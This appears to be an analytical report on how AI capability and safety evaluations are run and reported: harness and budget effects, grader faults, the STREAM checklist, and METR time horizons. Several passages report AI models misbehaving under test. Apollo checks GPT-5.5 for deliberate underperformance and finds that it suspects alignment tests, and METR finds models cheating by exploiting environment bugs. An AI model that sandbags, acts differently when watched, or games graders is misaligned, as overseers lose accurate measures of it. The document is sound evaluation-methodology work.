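The same design favors the newer model. Suppose an old and a new model each resist 80% of attacks but have unrelated weak spots. If testers keep only the attacks that beat the old model, the old model will score 0% and the new one 80%, although they are equally robust. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to train Astra. This helps prevent a model from scoring well merely because it has learned to recognize its training attacks, but it does not remove the newer model's advantage.

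Another of OpenAI's tests should be less affected by this problem, because its attackers adjust their strategy to the model's answers. OpenAI also reports the result for different attacker budgets. With a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it resists all n. If it resists each attempt with probability q, and the attempts are independent, it passes with probability qⁿ. A model that resists 99% of single attempts would then resist ten in a row about 90% of the time and a hundred in a row about 37% of the time. Two developers with equally strong safeguards could therefore publish 99% and 37% if one tested with a budget of one attempt and the other with a hundred.

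The cyber results in the GPT-6 Astra report depend on how testers combine runs. Irregular, an outside security company, tested the model on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine scenarios at least once and GPT-5.6 Sol solved six, a ratio of 1.5. Their average success rates were 59% and 27%, a ratio of about 2.2. OpenAI's summary of Irregular's work omits the number of attempts per scenario and the token budget. Without the number of attempts, readers can't compare these counts of scenarios solved at least once with another model's.

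Two results in the same report are hard to reconcile. OpenAI found that Astra could build a working exploit against a hardened operating system (one set up to resist attack) within 12 hours. Irregular tested Astra on its FrontierCyber suite, which also used real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, but Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The findings can both be true if the testers attacked different products or meant different things by "hardened". Readers can't check this because OpenAI withheld the product names and configurations, as the systems might still be unpatched. The discrepancy matters because OpenAI's description of its Critical level for cyber refers to attacks on many well-protected systems.

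### STREAM's checklist

McCaslin and colleagues wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* to make gaps like these easier to spot. Its first version has 28 criteria in six groups and applies to benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a developer must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many items the test has, and how the grading worked |
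| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact model version and the safeguards active during the test |
| Model performance | 3 | The number of runs and the uncertainty of the score |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would show that the conclusion is wrong |

Most tests do not have to meet all 28 criteria because some are alternatives. For example, three apply if people graded the answers, and three others apply if a model did.

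STREAM's three lead authors started from an earlier checklist by their co-author Luca Righetti, and each wrote a separate draft based on the shortcomings they had seen in recent model reports. They merged the drafts and asked 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies for comments. The experts had experience with transparency standards, biological and chemical tests, or research on misuse. Five people then used a near-final version to score two recent model reports, and the team clarified the wording in response to their feedback. STREAM is not a consensus statement of the kind behind a core outcome set, because the authors were free to reject the experts' advice.

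A grader gives each criterion one point if the report satisfies it, half a point if the report partially satisfies it, and zero otherwise. Most criteria have a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit. For example, the criterion about ruling a capability in or out gives half a point if the developer states whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. For a full point, the developer must also give the score ranges, justify them, and disclose whether it set them before or after running the test.

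In an invented example, a developer commits in advance to treating a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, because undergraduates in science and engineering score 60%. A higher score is only minor evidence of danger, since answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping in a real laboratory. A reader who knows this will interpret a score of 65% very differently from one who sees only the number.

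STREAM gives no credit for information that appears only in another document. If the creators of a benchmark published human scores and the developer's report leaves them out, the developer loses the points. The rule is meant to let readers find all the evidence in one place, though it seems harsh on a developer that provides a link. Developers also change published tests. OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, into an open-ended one for its o3 model to make it harder and more realistic. A reader who looked up the original human scores would have been comparing answers to different questions. OpenAI now includes the change in the test's name, which appears as "ProtocolQA Open-Ended" in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026).

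One criterion is how long a developer allowed for interpreting the results before release. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. Readers can use these dates to judge how much time OpenAI had to act on unexpected results. The dates don't show that OpenAI rushed its decision, since it had the preliminary findings for more than two weeks.

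STREAM's main limitation is that it measures only the quality of reporting. A developer could run an irrelevant test with weak elicitation, describe it perfectly and earn full marks. STREAM therefore warns against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. Full marks also wouldn't make two reports comparable, because the developers may have used different tests.

The first version also doesn't fully cover uplift studies or red-teaming, in which experts attack a model or its safeguards. The authors expect that extending it to cyber would be relatively straightforward. This would be useful because STREAM's questions about runs and uncertainty would expose gaps like the missing attempt counts in the summary of Irregular's tests.

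### An automated audit of 100,000 results

Somebody has to read each report to grade it with STREAM. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that automates a broader check. The platform collects published results from leaderboards, evaluation software and other public sources, matches different names used for the same model or test, and flags missing information. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organizations.

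The matching step distinguishes outcomes that share only a name. For example, someone might report that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH", a family of mathematics tests. The platform traces that number to one source, which reported accuracy on the advanced portion of one version, MATH-500. This is much like specifying a clinical outcome in more detail than its domain.

Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks, the researchers required only the maximum number of tokens and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. For tests in which a model works through a task with tools, they also required the harness and the evaluation's plan and limits. None of these tests had the plan or the limits reported.

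The 96.5% figure may overstate how much developers conceal, because the platform's records can lack a setting that a developer published somewhere the software didn't collect from. But the list of required settings is so short that a developer can report all of them and still leave the result impossible to reproduce.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outside party had published results. Developers reported none of the basic settings, while outside parties reported an average of 16.6%. The gap may be partly because outside parties often use standard software that records settings automatically, but developers could use the same software.

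Outside checks are rare. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Among 181 groups of results in which several organizations had reported the same metric, 94 (51.9%) had scores more than 5% apart. The share was 7.2% among all pairs with more than one reporter. The larger figure is probably the better guide to what happens when separate organizations measure the same thing, but the 181 groups are a tiny and unrepresentative part of the corpus, so they don't show that half of all published scores are unreliable.

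The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. Suppose a benchmark has 30 questions and a model has an 80% chance of answering each one correctly. About 63% of the time, two runs under identical conditions will differ by at least two questions, which is more than 5%. Benchmarks with thousands of questions would rarely produce such a gap by chance. Without knowing how many questions each test had, a reader can't tell how many of the 94 divergent groups reflect different settings rather than chance.

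Most of the corpus is general benchmarks, such as those in mathematics and coding, so it provides only indirect evidence about dangerous-capability evaluations. Independent reporting was more common for safety benchmarks, with results coming only from the developer for 0.8% of them, compared with 15.1% for tests of models working as agents. But a platform built on public results will largely miss private tests such as Bio-Probe, for which independent reporting is hardest.

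Developers' choices of safety tests overlap little even though many tests have been published. HELM Safety, a Stanford project that ran a common set of safety benchmarks on many models, cited a count from early 2024 of roughly a hundred published safety benchmarks, of which developers had used only about a dozen to evaluate leading models. The count is now out of date, but the pattern resembles one in schizophrenia research, where researchers kept inventing scales that nobody else used.

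### Signs of selective reporting

McCaslin and colleagues list several practices that make a model look better than a fuller report would, such as publishing only results obtained with safeguards on. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much this can hide. The group tested several versions of the model on a benchmark of requests for help with evading screening. The versions shared the same saved checkpoint but had different safeguards. Every version with full production safeguards refused the task. An early version with its classifiers switched off rarely refused, unlike comparable versions of earlier OpenAI models.

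So the model had lost one layer of protection, and the classifiers had hidden this. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off. A report that covered only the released product would have shown every request being refused both before and after the update.

The best-known example of choosing among versions comes from general benchmarks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote between two anonymous answers, before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores had independent errors, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average. Real variants differ in quality, so choosing the best of them also brings some improvement, but publishing the winning score without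 mentioning the others is misleading. McCaslin and colleagues cite the study as a warning about what might happen with safety tests, but do not claim that it has already happened.

They also mention companies that compared a new model with competitors' outdated scores. OpenAI partly avoids this by showing later versions of its own older models, although those versions may differ from the ones people originally used.

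Developers can also influence the overall picture by choosing which tests to retire. OpenAI dropped two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, because recent models scored near the top. It dropped a test of AI research skill after finding questions that were impossible to solve under the test conditions. Both are good reasons, but OpenAI made these decisions after seeing results, and readers have little way of knowing whether it would have looked as hard for faults in a test with more favorable scores.

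Developers sometimes have an incentive to select high scores to report. A high score on a hacking test is alarming to a regulator but attractive to a security company looking to buy a tool for finding flaws. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyber and planned to give selected organizations more access to the model for defensive work through its Daybreak program. In a typical drug trial, by contrast, the sponsor nearly always wants a larger benefit and fewer side effects. An auditor who looked only for suspiciously low scores could miss exaggerated ones.

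### No register of planned tests

None of these examples shows how common selective reporting is. Chan and colleagues found that trialists were more likely to report significant results fully by comparing published outcomes with a list of planned ones. AI developers have no equivalent of ClinicalTrials.gov. If a company reports 12 dangerous-capability tests, all with reassuring scores, readers can't tell from the report whether it ran only those 12 or ran 30 and left out the worrying ones.

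The emerging standards partly cover advance plans. STREAM's criteria include whether a developer registered in advance the conditions under which it would abandon its conclusions. The Evaluation Cards platform has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, and Ghosh and colleagues found it empty for every benchmark. That is weak evidence about developers' habits, because the platform introduced the field and few people would have had a reason to fill it in.

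As a partial substitute, auditors can treat a developer's previous model report as a rough plan for the next one and ask why a test has disappeared. OpenAI makes this easier by explaining some of its test replacements. In a dated change log for the GPT-6 Astra report, it also discloses that it corrected some health scores after finding a misconfigured test and removed a chart that compared two measures. Auditors can use these methods to find tests that a developer has stopped reporting, but not tests it has never reported.

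A register would be harder to design for AI tests than for drug trials. A trial usually produces one set of data at great expense, while a developer can cheaply run a test on dozens of checkpoints during training. Each entry would have to specify the task set, metric, budget, harness, safeguards, which checkpoint counts, and how many runs the developer will make. Otherwise a company could register a test honestly and then report only the most favorable run.

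Plans also change for good reasons. OpenAI gave SecureBio new versions of GPT-6.2 Astra partway through testing, and at least one fixed a fault that SecureBio had found. A useful register would have to allow such changes but keep the original entry and the earlier result, as trial registers do.

### What developers withhold, and who can check it

Publishing every detail of a dangerous-capability evaluation would sometimes be reckless. A description of how a model broke into a widely used database could help criminals before the owner fixes the flaw. A full answer to a question about modifying a pathogen might help would-be attackers. For this reason, OpenAI keeps its detailed scenarios for biological attacks private, but it has shared them with selected outside parties for feedback.

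STREAM lets developers leave sensitive details out of a report without losing points if they use third-party attestation. The developer gives the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement about them in the report. Developers can also redact part of an answer and still show how hard the question was. In STREAM's example, readers learn that the missing protocol steps run to about 600 words and that the question was of roughly average difficulty.

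Attestation works best for claims that an outsider can confirm in a sentence, for instance that a test had 200 questions and that experts reviewed the answers. It is less useful when most of the evidence is withheld, because readers then have to trust the outside body's conclusion without being able to check it.

Developers may withhold details to protect proprietary methods as well as for security. McCaslin and colleagues wanted to avoid making developers reveal such methods. Details of a flaw become less sensitive once it is fixed, but a research method may stay valuable to competitors for years. Outsiders can't tell why a detail was redacted unless the developer or the attesting body tells them.

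Readers learn more when an outside tester publishes its own findings. SecureBio described the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra in its own post. In its June report on Mythos 5, by contrast, Anthropic described METR's testing itself, as consistent with Anthropic's view that the model remained well below the company's human engineers at AI research. That description may be accurate, but an outside tester can disagree with a developer in public much more easily if it writes its own account.

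Even a trustworthy attestation covers only one developer's test. If OpenAI shows its task set and budget to one institute and Anthropic shows its own to another, each institute can confirm that the report it checked is accurate, but neither can tell whether a score of 40% means the same thing for both models. One body would need to see both sets of details to judge that, and it would need permission to publish how they differ.

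## Experiments that change the test and keep the model

Auditors who find a gap between two developers' scores usually can't tell whether the models or the tests caused it. An experimenter can measure the effect of the test by running the same model on the same tasks and changing part of the method. OpenAI's playbook for outside testers cites several experiments of this kind to argue that the harness and the budget are part of the result. These experiments show that the method can matter a great deal, but many of them use general tests of coding, mathematics or puzzles, so the size of the effect in a particular safety test may be different.

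### Budget and memory

The playbook's main example of a budget effect is AISI's tenfold increase in tokens, which raised performance on cyber ranges by up to 59%. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) describe a broader AISI experiment in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks with one shared harness, and ran each task ten times. They told the model whether each submitted answer was right in half of the runs, and only that the answer had been saved in the other half. The model could keep submitting answers in both cases.

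| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the experiment | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
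| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

A small budget would barely lower scores on HealthBench but would lower them a lot on Humanity's Last Exam, and a tester could not have known this without trying a larger budget. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on 12 tasks and the gain varied widely between models. The researchers also reused AISI's data on 71 hacking puzzles, where all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

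Newer models usually made better use of the extra tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. A small budget can therefore hide part of the difference between an old model and a new one, even if both get the same number of tokens.

The score also depends on how testers divide the budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models solved 41.7% of questions when they used the whole budget in one long run. When the researchers split the same total into ten short runs and counted a question as solved if any run succeeded, the models solved 60.6%. On FrontierMath, splitting the budget raised scores by less than three points on average and lowered them for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

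Repeated submissions raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25.2 points when the model learned whether its answers were right, and by 9.3 points when it did not. This feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can often see immediately whether an exploit worked, but less realistic for someone asking open-ended questions about biology.

On long tasks, a model's performance also depends on what the harness keeps from earlier steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out by playing. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, used a deliberately plain harness that discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record became too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score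 on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI's headline figures combine the two changes, so they don't show how much each contributed.

ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra both with its standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and with OpenAI's own memory features. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. With OpenAI's features, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort level, and its best score was 99.9%. A tester who used only OpenAI's features would have concluded that reasoning effort hardly affects the score.

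### One benchmark, two harnesses

CORE-Bench Hard requires a model to reproduce results from scientific papers using the papers' code and data. It is part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that tests many models in the same way. The HAL team had used its own harness, CORE-Agent, until the researcher Nicholas Carlini tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. The team confirmed his results in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The scores below come from that post and from HAL's *Claude Code* results page.

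| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 was the best of these four models with CORE-Agent and the worst with Claude Code. HAL's page on *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* also lists a score of only 33% for Opus 4.5 with a third, general-purpose harness.

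Some of these differences may be due to chance. The benchmark has 45 tasks, so the standard error of a score is about 7 percentage points. Opus 4.1's drop of four tasks could easily be chance, but Opus 4.5's gain of 16 tasks is very unlikely to be chance.

The HAL team wasn't sure why Opus 4.5 gained so much. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and held back stronger ones.

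A model does not always do better with its developer's harness. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's counterpart to it, with METR's own general-purpose harnesses on long, mostly technical tasks. METR resampled its results many times to gauge the role of chance. Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's simple harness in 50.7% of the samples, about what one would expect if the two were equally good. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's harness in only 14.5%. METR also quadrupled the token budget for Claude Code in case it had been too small, but the preliminary result barely changed.

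Claude Code added 36 points to Opus 4.5's score on one set of tasks and apparently nothing on another. METR's simple harness may have been better than CORE-Agent, or Claude Code may suit scientific code better than METR's tasks. Either way, a tester can't measure a harness's benefit once and apply it as a correction to other tests.

### When the grader is at fault

The HAL team also found that its grading program had rejected correct answers because of tiny rounding differences, and that some questions had more than one valid interpretation. After the team regraded eight tasks by hand and removed one that had become impossible, Opus 4.5's score with Claude Code rose from 78% to 95%. These problems had been hard to see when the best models scored about 20%, because few models got far enough to have a correct answer rejected. A faulty grader can therefore penalize strong models more than weak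 ones.

Grading errors can also look like harness effects. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined HAL's results on a test in which models change flight reservations for simulated customers. HAL had run nine models with both a general-purpose harness and one written for the test. On the 41 tasks that involved the reservation database, the general-purpose harness scored 13 points lower. But the grader ran only if a conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose harness often stopped after a last message without ending the conversation. HAL therefore graded only 51% of the general-purpose harness's runs, compared with 98% of the other harness's, and recorded the rest as failures.

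Liu graded the missing runs from the saved records. The general-purpose harness's average rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap disappeared. Much of the gain came from tasks that a model passes if it leaves the database unchanged, but in 23 of the newly graded runs the model had correctly made a required change. HAL's maintainers confirmed the problem and added warnings to the leaderboard but left the old scores in place.

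Liu found a similar problem with costs, which HAL had counted twice in 44 of the 94 leaderboard rows that could be matched to logs. HAL lists Opus 4.5's run on CORE-Bench at $169 with CORE-Agent and $87 with Claude Code. Without the logs, a reader can't tell whether Claude Code really halved the cost.

Even a correct repair can change a ranking. When the maintainers of τ²-bench, another customer-service test, fixed its grader and announced the change, Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth with the same answers as before.

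The choice of summary can also change a model's rank. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card gives AISI's results on expert-level hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 had the highest score of any model AISI had tested when one success in five runs counted as solving a task (90.5%), but the second highest for single runs (66.7%). The margins of error were 13 and 16 points, so the change in rank may be due to chance.

### Wording, refusals and awareness of being tested

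Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarizes tests in which Princeton researchers ran 14 models five times on each task. The same model often succeeded on one run and failed on the next under identical conditions. Models also failed when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning, though they often coped well with technical faults such as a service timing out. The comment doesn't report how much the rewording lowered scores.

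Testers can also change how much they tell the model. CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, has one version that describes the flaw to exploit and another that gives only the general task. OpenAI used the second, in which the model must first find the flaw. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested four models on simulated networks with the same tools and a one-hour limit per attack. GLM-5.2's success rate ranged from 10.8% to 41.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 8.1% to 36.2%, apparently depending on how much the models knew about the target.

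Because refusals can hide a capability, OpenAI gave both AISI and CAISI two versions of GPT-5.5, one close to the released model and one that refused fewer cyber requests. CAISI's experts started with the first version and switched to the second when the first refused. This is a sensible way to find out what the model can do, but it doesn't measure the effect of refusals. To measure that, testers would have to run both versions on every task and publish both scores.

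A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it had a reason to. In one condition, the model had information suggesting that a high score might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. It still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. But in 52% of samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or strong signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the version without the incentive.

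A high score is reassuring only if the model would have behaved the same way without suspecting that it was being tested. Across Apollo's tests, signs of this suspicion appeared in 22.1% of GPT-5.5's samples, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4. If some models recognize tests more often than others, and recognizing a test changes how they behave, then giving every model the same test does not put them in the same situation.

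### Why a shared method is not enough

All these results fit a simple model:

score = model effect + method effect + interaction + noise

Each effect is a difference from the overall average. The model effect is how much better or worse a model does than other models, averaged over methods. The method effect is how much a method raises or lowers scores in general. The interaction is the extra gain or loss from pairing a particular method with a particular model. Noise is the variation between identical runs.

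Suppose testers run two models with two harnesses, and repeat each combination often enough that noise is negligible.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 65 | 52.5 |
| Model B | 50 | 55 | 52.5 |
| Average | 45 | 60 | 52.5 |

Model B scores 10 points higher than model A with harness 1, and model A scores 10 points higher with harness 2. Both rankings correctly describe the results. The models have the same average score, so their model effects are zero. Scores average 15 points higher with harness 2 than with harness 1, which is the difference in method effects. Without an interaction, both models would score 45 with harness 1 and 60 with harness 2. The interaction moves each score 5 points up or down from there, producing both 10-point leads.

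Suppose that A's developer reports 65 using harness 2 and B's developer reports 50 using harness 1. The 15-point gap comes entirely from the method. If both developers had used the same harness, subtracting one score from the other would have canceled out the method effect. The difference in interactions would have remained, so the choice of harness would have determined which model scored higher.

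Noise makes real interactions harder to identify. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 trailed Opus 4.1 by 9 points with CORE-Agent and led it by 36 with Claude Code, a swing of about 44 points when calculated from unrounded scores. If the four scores are independent, the standard error of that swing is about 14 points. The interaction is therefore probably real, although Opus 4.1's 9-point lead with CORE-Agent might be noise.

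*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used mixed-effects models to estimate these effects from about 30,000 runs on nine HAL benchmarks. It also calculated reliability, which runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of the relevant variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for combinations of a model and a harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models alone. A leaderboard that helps buyers choose a product can therefore still be a poor guide to which underlying model is more capable.

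More tasks would help surprisingly little. With h harnesses and an unlimited number of tasks, reliability for models cannot exceed

V(model) / (V(model) + V(interaction) / h)

where V is the variance of each effect. If the two variances were equal, the limit would be 0.50 with one harness, 0.67 with two and 0.80 with four. Hardy and colleagues estimated that unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On a web-browsing benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, it would go from 0.148 to 0.153.

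These estimates are rough because six of the nine benchmarks had only two harnesses. Some of the apparent harness effects on the airline test may also come from the grading failures that Liu found. On a separate measure of how similar the model rankings from two harnesses are, Online-Mind2Web scored 0.15, but the 95% interval ran from near zero to 0.58. CORE-Bench Hard scored highest of the nine, at 0.85. Two harnesses can therefore produce similar rankings of a large group of models and still reverse the order of two that somebody wants to compare.

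### Three kinds of claim

OpenAI distinguishes claims about capability, comparisons between models and claims about safeguards. The equation helps explain why they need different setups.

A claim about what a model can do should take into account its score with a harness that suits it unusually well. In the invented example, the testers should report 65 for model A, because a criminal who wanted to use it would presumably choose harness 2.

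OpenAI accepts either one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses for a comparison. A set seems better when testers have the resources to run it. With a single harness, they can't tell a 10-point lead that would reverse under another harness from one that would hold.

The setup of a safeguard test should match the resources and skill of the attackers it represents. To attack GPT-5.5's safeguards, AISI's experts used Codex to build a custom harness that kept the attack pattern in the conversation from turn to turn. A test that used only simple prompts would have supported a much narrower claim. But a test that allows more money or skill than the attackers in question have will overstate the danger. To compare two developers' safeguards, testers should probably give the attackers the same resources in both tests and let them choose different attacks, since a trick that works on one product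 may be useless against another.

### Who should choose the harness

OpenAI advises outside testers on getting the best performance from its models. It also asks them to include at least one baseline run with Codex in capability tests, because users are likely to use the models through that kind of interface. A plain harness can be unfair, for instance if it discards reasoning that a model was trained to keep. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. The two sides also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an outdated interface for OpenAI's model, which would have made the shared test less equal than it looked.

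One objection to letting a developer recommend the harness is that the developer then helps design the test of its own model. It has more reason to look for settings that raise a puzzle score than for settings that raise a bioweapons score. It can also train a model to work with its own harness, which independent testers and smaller companies cannot easily match.

This objection is much weaker if testers use the developer's harness in addition to their own. If they try both in a dangerous-capability evaluation and take the higher score as the result, the developer can't lower the result by recommending a bad harness, though it can still withhold a good one. METR's results are a reason to try both, since GPT-5 did no better with Codex than with a general-purpose harness. On tests where a high score is good publicity, comparing the developer's score with the score from the shared harness shows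 how much depends on the developer's settings.

ARC Prize's testing policy now allows it to report results with its standard harness and with the provider's features, labeled separately. Staff and board members with an interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it, and outside academics review the policy. These rules can't remove every doubt, because OpenAI's features preserve reasoning that ARC Prize can't read. The policy also limits spending to $10,000 per run, but every GPT-6 Astra score in ARC Prize's table cost more than $17,000, so readers should check what a score cost before comparing it with an earlier model's score.

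McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting every model's scores over the same wide range of budgets, so that readers can compare models at equal budgets and also see how well each did at the top of the range. With a single limit, evaluators have to choose between comparing models and showing what they can do. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a set of cyber tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple harness. AISI acknowledges that this setup understates what models can do, but without the limit the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate the measure it was using to compare them.

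Harnesses don't form a scale like this, and testers can never try them all. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose in *Declare and Justify* that regulators require developers to state that their elicitation was adequate, explain why, and let outside experts review the explanation. They argue that if the explanation fails, nobody should draw conclusions about the model beyond the specific tests. They think developers may be able to justify the claim for misuse by people, provided testers have better access to the model than the public does. They see no way yet to justify it for harm that a model might cause on its own, partly because the model might underperform on purpose.

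## Tests run the same way on several developers' models

An outside organization can avoid many of the mismatches between developers' reports by testing several companies' models itself. It can give every model the same tasks, apply one scoring rule and combine the results the same way. If two models get different scores, readers have fewer reasons to suspect that the test caused the difference. But the tester still has to choose which outcome to measure, and testers have made different choices.

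### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a task length, is the most widely discussed measure of this kind. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it.

METR first times paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If one person took one hour and another took four, the length would be two hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks.

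METR then tries the model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness, and runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Software grades the runs. Reviewers look for runs where the model cheated, and METR checks whether the token budget was large enough.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The curve can be written as

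P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 80%.

The choice of reliability level can change which model leads. Suppose model A has a 50% horizon of four hours and b = 1, while model B has a 50% horizon of three hours and b = 2. The formula gives an 80% horizon of one hour for A and an hour and a half for B, so B leads at 80% reliability even though A leads at 50%. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates over the years, but two models can still rank differently at the two levels.

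People often misread the result. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being even on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

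The human times come from people new to the problem, so an employee who already knows the code would probably be faster. The tasks also have clear goals that software can check. METR found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

OpenAI cites METR's time horizon as a good example of a fixed setup, because METR applies the same tasks, scoring and curve-fitting to every model and chooses from a small set of harnesses. The harness can still differ between models, so METR's approach lies between one shared harness and the best setup for each model.

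The small number of tasks is a more serious weakness. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique, points out that the leading models' horizons moved from one hour to four during 2025, and that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. If a model always passes or always fails each task, a success rate near 50% on 14 tasks has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The curve also uses results from shorter and longer tasks, which reduces the uncertainty, but a handful of tasks could still determine which of two similar models has the longer measured horizon.

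### Successes won by cheating

METR's correction for shortcuts cut GPT-5.4's horizon from about 13 hours to about 6, which could easily have changed the model's rank. A rival model with a horizon of 8 hours would have ranked below GPT-5.4 before the correction and above it afterwards.

The problem was worse when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which it detected cheating.

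| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that most affect the curve's position.

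METR's usual rule treats all developers equally, but it combines what a model can do with how readily it cheats, and a reader may want to know these separately. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on many developers' models, reports cheating as a separate outcome. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. With differences that large, a rule about cheating could affect one developer's time horizon far more than another's. METR believes that cheating rates also depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks.

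### New tasks under the same name

METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the time horizon in January. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The removed and revised tasks generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. METR also increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, although it had timed people on only five of these.

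METR then re-ran some of the older models.

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 114 | Not re-run | |
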